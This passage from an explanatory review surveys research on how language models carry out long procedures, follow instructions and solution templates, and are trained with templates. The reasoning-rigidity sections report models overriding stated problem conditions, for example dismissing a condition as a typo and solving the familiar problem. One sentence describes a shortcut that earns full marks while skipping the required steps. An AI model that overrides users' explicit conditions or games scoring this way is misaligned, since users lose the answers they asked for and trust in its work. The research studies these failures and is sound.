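The prompt was partly responsible for the missing steps. It included instructions to show all intermediate steps but also to output only the final answer, an ambiguity that Panda and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo-3-7B showed intermediate values in 1.5% of its outputs and got 2% of its answers right. In one example from the paper, the model answered 42, the number used in the prompt to illustrate the answer format, when the correct answer was 8. It got 8 when it wrote out the steps. Its 2% score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can follow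 a procedure.

The numbers could also be very large, with half of the results in the multiplication problems above 6 × 10³¹. The marking program compared answers to three decimal places, but for decimal inputs the reference answers came from ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. A model that multiplied exactly could therefore still be marked wrong. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

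Accuracy falls less with length when the numbers stay small, but the drop is still substantial. In procedures where every value was below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% at 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% at 85 to 95 steps. Some of the step-level errors were only approximations. With a tolerance of 1% instead of 0.1%, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small completed 85% of steps before its first error, up from 52%.

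The scores can also be too high. For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of the examples had a right answer despite a wrong intermediate step. This can happen if the procedure never uses the wrong value again. Also, the result of the procedure in the table is always x²/y, so a model given 6 and 3 could skip the steps and compute 36/3 = 12. It would get full marks, although the prompt ruled out this shortcut.

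The averages also understate how well the best models did on the easier problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.6% across the whole test. But on two sets with a look-back of 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, one with addition and one with mixed operations, it answered 96.8% of problems correctly and got every step right in 99.3%. These sets included procedures of up to 95 steps.

### How small errors add up

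If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes mistakes independently, and never corrects them, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 95 steps correctly is 0.99⁹⁵, or about 38%. The assumption that mistakes go uncorrected is reasonable for the arithmetic test, where the models almost never gave a right answer after a wrong first one.

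Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how long a procedure can be before success falls to 50%:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible procedure about ten times as long.

A solution template usually has only a few steps, but a step such as "solve the equation that remains" may take a dozen operations. Errors compound with each operation, so even a three-step template can lead to a long, error-prone calculation.

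A constant error rate per step can't explain the averages in the arithmetic study. Panda and colleagues measured average success rates of 63% on five-step procedures and 20% on 95-step procedures. At a constant error rate, 63% success over five steps implies 91.2% accuracy per step (the fifth root of 0.63), which would give only about 0.02% success over 95 steps. Starting from the 20% instead implies 98.3% accuracy per step, which would give 92% success over five steps.

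| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 63% | 20% |
| One rate, fitted to 5 steps (91.2% per step) | 63% | 0.02% |
| One rate, fitted to 95 steps (98.3% per step) | 92% | 20% |
| Half the models at 99% per step, half at 80% | 64% | 19% |

The last row is invented, but it comes close to both measurements. Its weak models fail quickly and contribute almost nothing at 95 steps, so the average there depends almost entirely on the strong ones. The real models were similarly mixed, with overall scores from 1.5% to 60%. Mixing easy additions with very large multiplications has the same effect.

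Formatting failures distort the calculation further. The formula counts an answer in the wrong format as a mistake in execution. On a five-step procedure, it spreads that failure over only five steps, which makes each step look much less reliable than it was. Missing answers are more common on longer procedures, so they lower the curve there too.

Panda and colleagues found that models completed an average of 89% of a five-step procedure before their first error, but 28% of a 95-step procedure. That is about 4.4 steps of the shorter procedure and 27 of the longer one. If accuracy per step is constant, the 89% figure implies a rate of about 96%, at which a model would complete about 25% of a 95-step procedure. The fall to 28% is therefore roughly what longer procedures would produce by themselves, and it doesn't show that models become less accurate at each step as they go. Because these figures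 are averages over ten models, they also don't show that any one model has a constant error rate.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that a constant, independent error rate also fits the results badly when models are tested separately. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and repeatedly multiplying and adding. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

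Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is the level of noise, r, and the other is roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When the second number is 2, accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

With an invented noise level of r = 0.001, Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives an accuracy of over 99.9% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 95. A constant error rate that also gave 67% at length 30 would give 88% at length 10 and 28% at length 95. In their account, models therefore make almost no errors on short procedures, but accuracy drops steeply on longer ones, which could look like the sudden collapse in the Apple test. The formula fitted most of their results well but failed completely on one task, and a good fit doesn't prove that accumulated noise in attention causes the errors.

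### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

An early mistake carries a wrong value into later steps, and it could also make the model more likely to make another mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "drive" is 14 and "alone" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 14 to 9. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

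Without any written reasoning, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needs no extra knowledge. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, even when the researchers scored each addition from the model's own previous total, right or wrong.

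To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which they controlled how many of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, smaller models were somewhat less accurate than at the start, which suggests that a long conversation lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history. They call this self-conditioning, since the model is in effect continuing a pattern of mistakes.

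Larger models solved only part of the problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but they still got worse when those turns contained errors. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for finite-state machines, which move between states according to fixed rules. Larger models did better on short runs, but early errors still spread through long ones.

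#### What thinking changes

When Qwen3 models could write a reasoning trace before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, and the test removed the traces from earlier turns, so the model started fresh on each turn. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

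This experiment tested errors in previous answers, so it doesn't show that thinking protects a model from an error in the trace it is still writing. A mathematical solution is normally written in one trace, where a sign error stays in the context as the model continues.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one response. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could add the values of no more than six words with at least 80% accuracy. With it, the limit was over 100 words for DeepSeek-R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5.

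Addition may make these models look better than they are, because the order doesn't matter and a model could add several numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped substantially.

Other remedies were less successful. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled the available space. The thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly benefited and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, though this suits a running total much better than a procedure that needs a value from 30 steps earlier.

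### Newer models and longer procedures

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler tested commercial models, which Panda and colleagues did not. Their paper, *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (November 2026), covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. One rule might be to replace a 0 with a 1, move right and stay in the same state.

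The prompt divided each move of the machine into seven small operations, such as finding the current state, reading the symbol beside it and looking up the matching rule. The model had to explain each operation, write out the new tape and wait for an instruction to continue. In the response that Lima and colleagues print, GPT-5.4 carries out all seven operations correctly and in order, uses the prompt's own terms and gets the right tape for that move.

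The researchers ran 116 machines that needed between 8 and 128 moves, and stopped each run at the first mistake. The share of runs without a mistake fell sharply after about 20 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but from 60 moves onward fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct. A quarter at 60 moves corresponds to an accuracy of nearly 98% per move, so most of these runs failed even though the model got almost every move right.

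GPT-5.4 did worse than the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on long runs it also did worse than GPT-5.2. This may reflect the settings more than the models' abilities, since Lima and colleagues left nearly all of them at their defaults. GPT-5.4 wrote about 6,000 tokens per run compared with Gemini's 37,000, although Gemini's runs also lasted longer. None of the four models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and those stronger models may last considerably longer.

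The models did better overall when they could see the whole conversation than when they saw only the current tape. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, improved accuracy by hiding earlier turns. The results may differ because Lima and colleagues ended a run as soon as the model made a mistake, so the history was a growing set of correct worked examples. These could help for the same reason that a history with mistakes does harm.

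A model can complete a much longer procedure if software tools do the arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code through 64 rounds of calculation. The model called the arithmetic tools in the right order and copied four large numbers from one call to the next. A full run takes 196 calls, and a single wrong digit makes the final code wrong.

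With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. If each call were 99% accurate, only 14% of runs would succeed, so the model must have been more reliable than that in the runs it finished. Another 71 runs never produced a code, although these include some that the researchers aborted during development. Several of the failed runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, a clear case of under-execution.

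Removing the model's reasoning from earlier turns made its success rate collapse. Moving the same text into ordinary messages didn't help, and the model then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Sinha and colleagues' thinking models succeeded without their earlier reasoning, but they only had to carry forward a running total, which is much easier than carrying forward the state of an MD5 calculation.

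Pai and Xian also replaced the software tools with a second copy of the model, which computed each operation three times and returned the majority answer. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors, and the remaining failures came mainly from copying numbers incorrectly between calls. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that sustained a million-step task by dividing it up, detecting errors locally and voting. Such methods can make execution very reliable, but they run each step several times, so they lose the token savings that a template is supposed to bring.

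## Why do models set aside the method they were given?

A model can understand the instructions in a prompt and still fall back on a familiar solution pattern that goes against them, a tendency researchers call reasoning rigidity. In tests from 2025, several reasoning models did this more often with thinking turned on than with it off. The most likely cause is strong habits from training. Rewards based only on the final answer do not correct these habits. Most of the evidence concerns altered problems or formatting rules, so applying it to solution templates takes some inference.

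### Familiar problems with a condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a test set called ReasoningTrap by altering well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer works or is no longer needed. It has 80 puzzles and 84 mathematics problems, 34 adapted from the AIME and 50 from the hardest level of MATH-500. Many of the changes make a problem much easier. For example, one puzzle asks how to measure 3 gallons with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug.

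For the mathematics problems, a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, generated five variants of each original. Another model, o4-mini, then removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person checked the rest. Of the 1,100 variants, 84 remained.

To distinguish overriding a condition from misunderstanding it, the researchers gave gpt-4o-mini the first 15 paragraphs of each response and asked whether any part resembled a step in the reference solution. If it did, they counted the tested model as having understood the conditions. Their main score is accuracy among those runs alone, so a model that understood the conditions in 12 of 16 attempts and answered 6 of those 12 correctly would score 50%.

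The table gives this score without thinking and then with it. For DeepSeek, it compares the ordinary model V3 with the reasoning model R1.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45% → 33% | 51% → 35% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% → 24% | 55% → 27% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55% → 49% | 61% → 49% | 66% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 50% | 57% → 56% | 70% → 69% |
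| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% → 57% | 42% → 40% | 80% → 66% |

The Qwen3 comparison is the cleanest because each pair of scores comes from one model with thinking switched off and on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no gap in mathematics but lost 14 points on the puzzles. The altered AIME set has only 34 problems, so its margins of error are roughly 5 to 8 points. The 22-point drop for Qwen3-235B is therefore more certain than the 12-point drop for Qwen3-32B.

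Resembling a step in the reference solution is a loose test of understanding. Fifteen paragraphs may also cover all of a short answer but only the start of a long trace, which makes the two modes harder to compare. However, plain accuracy over all runs shows a similar gap on the altered AIME problems. Accuracy fell from 43% to 30% for Qwen3-32B and from 43% to 21% for Qwen3-235B, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

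Jang and colleagues also measured drift toward the familiar solution. They computed an embedding for each paragraph of a response and compared it with the reference solutions to the original and altered problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original problem's solution. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40%, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong solutions, contamination tended to grow as the trace went on.

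This suggests that a model can consider the usual method and still recover, as long as it doesn't stay with that method. But embeddings are an imprecise way to tell the methods apart, since the two solutions may share much of their wording. A paragraph that mentions the usual method only to reject it could also count as contamination.

### How models explain the condition away

The researchers sorted the overrides into three patterns. In one, which they call interpretation overload, the model rejects the plain meaning of a condition and looks for another. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle is normally about how fast a breeding population grows. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence. The corresponding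 non-reasoning model answered correctly.

Input distrust means treating a condition in the prompt as the user's mistake. One puzzle came with an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

In partial instruction attention, a model follows some instructions and neglects others, usually favouring the later or more noticeable ones. The closest example in the paper is an altered AIME problem that specifies that z is a positive real number. Models still treated z as a complex number with absolute value 4, as they would in the familiar version.

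All of these are conditions of the problem, and ReasoningTrap doesn't include any solution templates. Ignoring a condition changes the problem being solved, but a model can ignore a template and still answer the original problem correctly. The same habits could plausibly lead models to ignore both. Given the three-step template for finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, a model might write one equation for each fact and then go back to trying factor pairs. That would resemble partial attention, but ReasoningTrap doesn't show how often it happens.

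### Hints and shorter thinking

Jang and colleagues tried two fixes on Qwen3-32B. The first was a hint that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions. They wrote three versions of this hint, based on the three patterns. The second was a limit on the length of the thinking trace. At the limit, a program added a sentence about the user's limited time and closed the trace, which forced the model to answer.

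| Change | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 75% |
| Hint, three versions | 45%, 38%, 41% | 81%, 76%, 74% |
| Limit of 2,000 tokens | 54% | 31% |
| Limit of 6,000 tokens | 44% | 52% |
| Limit of 10,000 tokens | 40% | 58% |

The best hint brought the model's score on the altered problems back to what it was without thinking, and did not appear to lower its score on the originals. The tightest limit on reasoning raised the score on the altered problems more, but sharply lowered it on the originals, which need longer reasoning. Users could choose the right limit if they knew which kind of problem was coming, but the two kinds look alike.

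With that limit, the model also did much better on the altered problems than on the originals, so the altered ones are probably easier overall. With unrestricted thinking, it did far worse on the altered problems, apparently because the extra reasoning made them hard again.

More reasoning sometimes helped, though. Raising o4-mini's effort setting from low to medium increased its score from 31% to 42% on the altered AIME problems and from 39% to 52% on the altered MATH-500 problems. At high effort, it scored 37% and 53%. The study's main comparison uses o4-mini's low-effort scores, which are below the 38% and 43% scored by ChatGPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. At medium effort, o4-mini beat ChatGPT-4o on both sets.

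### Rules about the answer

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested whether reasoning models follow simple rules while solving mathematics problems. Its test set, MathIF, has 420 problems, ranging from grade-school word problems to the AIME, each with one, two or three added rules. A program can check all 15 types of rule, and none of them concerns the solution method. Examples include using no commas, answering only in Chinese, staying under 500 words and ending with a certain phrase.

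The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in only 50.7% of the items. Qwen3-32B did so in 43.8%, slightly less than Qwen3-4B. Models followed the rules more often on easy problems than on hard ones. The rules also made most models worse at math. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 59.8% to 36.4%.

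Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and obedience trade off against each other. Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that few responses were both correct and compliant, but the Llama model was correct 36% of the time and compliant 22% of the time, so only about 8% of its responses would be both if the two were independent. Across the 23 models, the better problem-solvers were usually also better at following rules.

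Their training experiments make a stronger case. They took models that had not yet had this kind of training and taught them to reason in different ways. The imitation training used reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | All rules followed | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
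| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Every kind of training improved performance in mathematics and reduced compliance. The format reward, a small bonus for using the markers that set off the reasoning trace, recovered most of the lost compliance but reduced the improvement in mathematics somewhat. Training had a much smaller effect in the other three models tested, where compliance started at 9% or 10% and never fell by more than about 2 points.

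When the rules were repeated at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B obeyed all of them in 59.3% of the items, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained less than 5 percentage points in compliance and lost 9 in accuracy.

### Does thinking draw attention away from the instructions?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that step-by-step reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, even on tasks without mathematics. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple checkable rules, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 more complicated instructions. Although the reasoning prompt told the model to think carefully about the constraints before answering, nearly every model did worse on IFEval with reasoning, and all did worse on ComplexBench.

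The loss from reasoning varied widely between models. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Claude's built-in thinking mode also scored 90.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning therefore had little effect on how well the strongest models tested followed simple instructions.

The researchers read more than 1,500 samples to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with structure and with unusual demands about words, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on planning the content and forgot a mechanical rule, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

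#### The attention measurements

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured the model's attention to the constraints while it wrote its answer. They identified the words in the prompt that expressed each constraint and averaged the attention weights on those words over all layers and answer tokens. They then compared answers written with and without reasoning.

Attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse. The main results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with examples from a few other models.

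Some of this drop in attention is expected because the attention weights for each new token add up to 1, so a reasoning trace takes a share that would otherwise go to earlier text. That alone need not stop a model from using the earlier text. The larger drop in the failures is still only a correlation. The model may have attended less to a rule because it was already writing an answer that broke it.

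#### Four remedies

The researchers then tried four ways of recovering the lost performance:

- *Worked examples* of corrected failures helped some models but badly hurt others. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- *Self-reflection*, in which the model checks its answer and revises it if necessary, raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3% on IFEval, well above its score without reasoning. On ComplexBench it made most models worse.
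- *Letting the model decide* whether to reason gave moderate gains, but models chose to reason too often.
- *A separate classifier*, trained for each model to predict when reasoning would help, was the most consistent. It raised Llama-3-8B from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval, still below its 75.2% without reasoning.

The last two remedies work mainly by turning reasoning off, which is little use for a hard mathematics problem. Checking the finished work against the instructions would be easier to apply to templates, because a model could check whether it had used each step. However, a model that ignored the template might also overrate its own compliance.

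### Newer models

Tests from 2026 show that models still tend to give familiar answers, though some do so much more than others. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days.

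Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% over both kinds, so the habit isn't inevitable.

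The researchers report that thinking was off for all nine models, so this kind of mistake can happen without long reasoning, even if long reasoning made it more common in Qwen3.

Other retests of thinking had mixed results. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, Claude Opus with thinking did best on questions that invite a false default assumption, with 87%. GPT-5.4 with thinking did worst on questions involving negations and exceptions, with 47%, behind the much older GPT-4o Mini at 73%. These scores move in steps of about 7 points, so each is probably based on only about 15 answers. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) returned to IFEval and found that thinking can make a model worse at particular kinds of constraint without this showing in its overall score.

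#### Asking for a particular technique

The 2026 test closest to the question of templates is in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues. They collected human solutions to competition problems, identified the technique in each, and asked models to solve the problems using those techniques. They left out any technique that GPT-OSS-120B had used without being asked, which left 445 requests across 237 problems. An attempt succeeded only if the solution was correct and a language model judged that the technique contributed meaningfully to it.

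The ratings are relative and come from comparing two models on each request. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating at 1,619, followed by GPT-5.4 at 1,484 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1,431. The small Qwen3-8B had 939. By the researchers' formula, GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 62% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 85% with Qwen3-8B, counting a tie as half a win.

More accurate models were generally also better at using a requested technique (rank correlation 0.89), which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because a wrong solution counts as a failure whatever technique it uses. But there were exceptions. Step-3.5-Flash solved 34% of the benchmark's problems under ordinary instructions, compared with 54% for Kimi-K2.5, yet it had a higher rating for using techniques. Such exceptions suggest that following a method is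 partly a separate skill.

Petrov and colleagues also asked models for several different solutions in one response. The average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, but the median model's accuracy fell by 11 points. Current models can use methods other than their preferred one when asked, but they may be less accurate when they do.

### Which explanation fits best?

#### Rewards for the final answer

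If training rewards only correct answers, a model gains nothing by reaching them the way the user asked. The MathIF experiments fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning on final answers reduced compliance, and in one model a small reward for format restored much of it.

However, imitation training, which involved no rewards, reduced compliance even more in Qwen2.5-7B. Answer-based training may still be partly responsible, since the traces came from QwQ-32B, which had itself learned through reinforcement learning, and Fu and colleagues kept only those with correct answers. A model trained to imitate such traces gets many examples of solving problems but few, if any, of following an unusual instruction along the way.

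Jang and colleagues compared several models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with different kinds of reward. On the altered AIME problems, all of them were less accurate overall than the original model. The models rewarded for intermediate steps didn't consistently do better than one rewarded only for the answer. The choice of reward may matter, but we can't tell how from this comparison because the models also differed in their data and training methods.

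#### Distance from the instruction

A reasoning trace can put thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer, and the model may lose track of the instruction. Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as traces grew longer. This could be because harder problems produce longer traces and also make rules harder to follow. But compliance also fell when the researchers extended traces by adding "Wait" each time the model was about to stop, which is better evidence that length itself matters.

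Repeating the rules near the answer also helped, as this explanation predicts. But repetition adds emphasis as well as reducing distance, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance. Their prompts mostly involved everyday writing tasks, where the reasoning was probably much shorter than a typical AIME trace, so their result doesn't rule out an effect for longer reasoning.

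Distance is a poor explanation for the most striking cases in ReasoningTrap, because in those cases the model explicitly mentions the condition and calls it a typing error.

#### Habits from training

The remaining explanation is that a familiar problem triggers a familiar solution. Fascendini and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each model had memorised real riddles, giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The original wording evidently led models toward the original answer.

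*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that models most often began building a solution before they had worked out what the problem required, whereas in successful reasoning traces they first identified the relevant features and constraints. A model that starts building early has already chosen a method by the time an unusual condition becomes important.

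Habit best explains why models replace a given method with one particular alternative, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same Qwen3 model did worse with thinking on, since its stored knowledge was the same in both modes. Perhaps a long trace gives the model more chances to return to the familiar solution, or training tuned the thinking mode for difficult problems. Rewards for final answers would then leave the habit in place, because the familiar solution is usually right on ordinary problems.

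For solution templates, habit and answer-based rewards seem to matter more than distance. In the logarithm problem, the model had a template in its prompt and still wrote a long solution that was largely its own. Distance may matter more for rules about the final answer, which the model has to apply at the end of its solution.

### When departing from the instructions is right

Some of the conditions in ReasoningTrap deserve to be distrusted. The paper prints six of its altered mathematics problems with solutions, and three are faulty. One asks for all real x such that

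(x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2,

given that x is not 1. The reference answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. A model that gave the correct answer would lose the mark.

Another problem assigns the integers from 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f taking six consecutive integers in any order, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The reference solution uses 2 to 7 for a to f and gets 2/72, or 1/36. Using 1 to 6 gives a smaller value, (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504, or 1/84. The third faulty problem asks for the least value of a sum, but none exists because one number must be greater than 1 and can be as close to 1 as desired.

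Six samples are too few to show how many of the 84 problems have such faults, but these got past both the automatic filter and the human check, so there are probably others. Such faults could also make thinking look more harmful than it is, because a model that reasons for longer is more likely to notice that −1 doesn't work. The puzzles seem less vulnerable to this problem, and Qwen3's losses on them were even larger.

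Real users also make typing errors, and a model that never allowed for them would be less useful. But in the Tower of Hanoi example, the model replaced a clear statement with its opposite, when it could have solved the puzzle as written and pointed out the possible typing error.

The case for departing from a *template* is stronger, because a template is usually only a means to an answer. Some templates are wrong for the problem, like the wrong strategies given to LLaDA, but even a correct method may not suit the model. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* tested this by giving two small reasoning models one strategy at a time, taken from human or model solutions. Strategies that were common in those solutions didn't necessarily produce higher accuracy when used as guidance.

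The researchers then trained a system to predict which strategies a particular model could use successfully. With up to five strategies chosen this way, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 67.3% to 74.0%. Choosing guidance by embedding similarity gave only 68.0%. Correct solutions were also more likely than incorrect ones to use at least one supplied strategy properly. This is consistent with the guidance helping, although easier problems could make both a correct answer and a well-executed strategy more likely.

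When only the answer matters, comparing accuracy with and without the template can help show whether a model was right to depart from it.

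## Can training make models use templates better?

Training can make a small reasoning model better at using guidance in its prompt. In the clearest test, from 2025, guidance raised a model's AIME score by about 4 points after reinforcement learning designed to teach the model to use it, but lowered the score by 3 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. Studies of other methods that train with templates also report higher accuracy, but most didn't measure whether the model followed a template, and some of their AIME gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

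Training with templates can serve two purposes. It can make a model better at following a template in its prompt. For the problem with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, such a model should carry out the template's three steps more reliably. Training can also teach the model the method itself, so that it writes two equations and removes an unknown without a template. Didolkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions written with reminders for this second purpose. Testing a trained model both with and without templates shows which of these it has learned.

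### TemplateRL: practice with general templates

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *TemplateRL*, gave a model templates while it practised mathematics problems. Their templates are much more general than the three steps for a sum and a product. Each is a sequence built from five actions: divide the problem into parts, analyse its conditions, take a single reasoning step, reason in a longer chain, or review earlier work. The method has five stages:

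1. *Search.* The model explores 500 seed problems from the MATH collection using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and concentrates on the branches that have done best so far. Each branch applies one of the five actions.
2. *Abstraction.* The system picks the best path for each problem, discards the mathematics and keeps the sequence of actions. Merging identical sequences leaves 103 templates.
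3. *Retrieval.* For each of 5,000 training problems, the model counts the conditions that the problem states. The system then picks the two templates whose seed problems had the closest average count.
4. *Guided practice.* The model writes 16 solutions to the problem, eight with each template, and receives the actions one at a time.
5. *Reward.* A solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes the more successful solutions more likely.

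The best path in stage 2 is the one with the highest score:

score = 0.95 × reward − 0.05 × number of actions

The scoring favours short paths. A path of three actions with a reward of 0.90 scores 0.705, slightly more than the 0.70 for a path of five actions with a perfect reward. During the search, the reward is how strongly the model's repeated answers agree, so the highest-scoring path could have a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the templates as coming from verified correct solutions.

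Counting conditions can work as a way to choose a template because these templates contain nothing about the topic. The equations x + y = 5 and xy = 6 count as two conditions, which points to dividing the problem and then reasoning in a chain. A geometry problem with two conditions could get the same template. Choosing templates by embedding similarity instead lowered average accuracy over three tests from 64.7% to 60.0%.

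#### How much did the templates add?

The main comparison is with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. TemplateRL adds templates to this method. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with AIME and AMC scores converted to the number of problems solved.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC |
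|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.2% | 5 of 30 | 22 of 40 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.6% | 9 of 30 | 24 of 40 |
| Model writes its own template, then solves | – | 7 of 30 | 25 of 40 |
| TemplateRL, chain-of-thought action only | 76.8% | 7 of 30 | 27 of 40 |
| TemplateRL, all five actions | 83.4% | 10 of 30 | 31 of 40 |

Wu and colleagues report a 99% improvement on the AIME, which amounts to solving five more problems. Each of the five other models in their main comparisons solved one more problem. The larger tests give better evidence. TemplateRL solved 36 more MATH-500 problems than GRPO, and the other five models gained an average of 1.6 to 6.2 points across eight tests.

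Some of the improvement probably didn't come from the templates' content. With only the chain-of-thought action, which offers no particular strategy, the model kept about two-fifths of its average gain over GRPO. TemplateRL also used a modified version of GRPO's training formula. Oat-Zero, which used that version without templates but with a different set of problems, solved only one fewer AIME problem.

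Templates may help most when a model is too weak to learn by itself. Ordinary GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after about 100 steps, with rewards falling from 0.3 to almost zero, while TemplateRL's rewards stayed above 0.25. A model that rarely gets the right answer has few successes to learn from, and using templates to guide it through a problem in stages should produce more.

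#### Did the trained model still receive templates?

Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether the trained model still gets templates in its prompt. They report the overhead of retrieving a template for each new question and estimate that guided generation takes about 1.8 times as long, which suggests that it does. But the standard prompt for their experiments contains no template. They don't compare the trained model with and without templates, so their results don't show whether it learned to follow them or internalized them during training.

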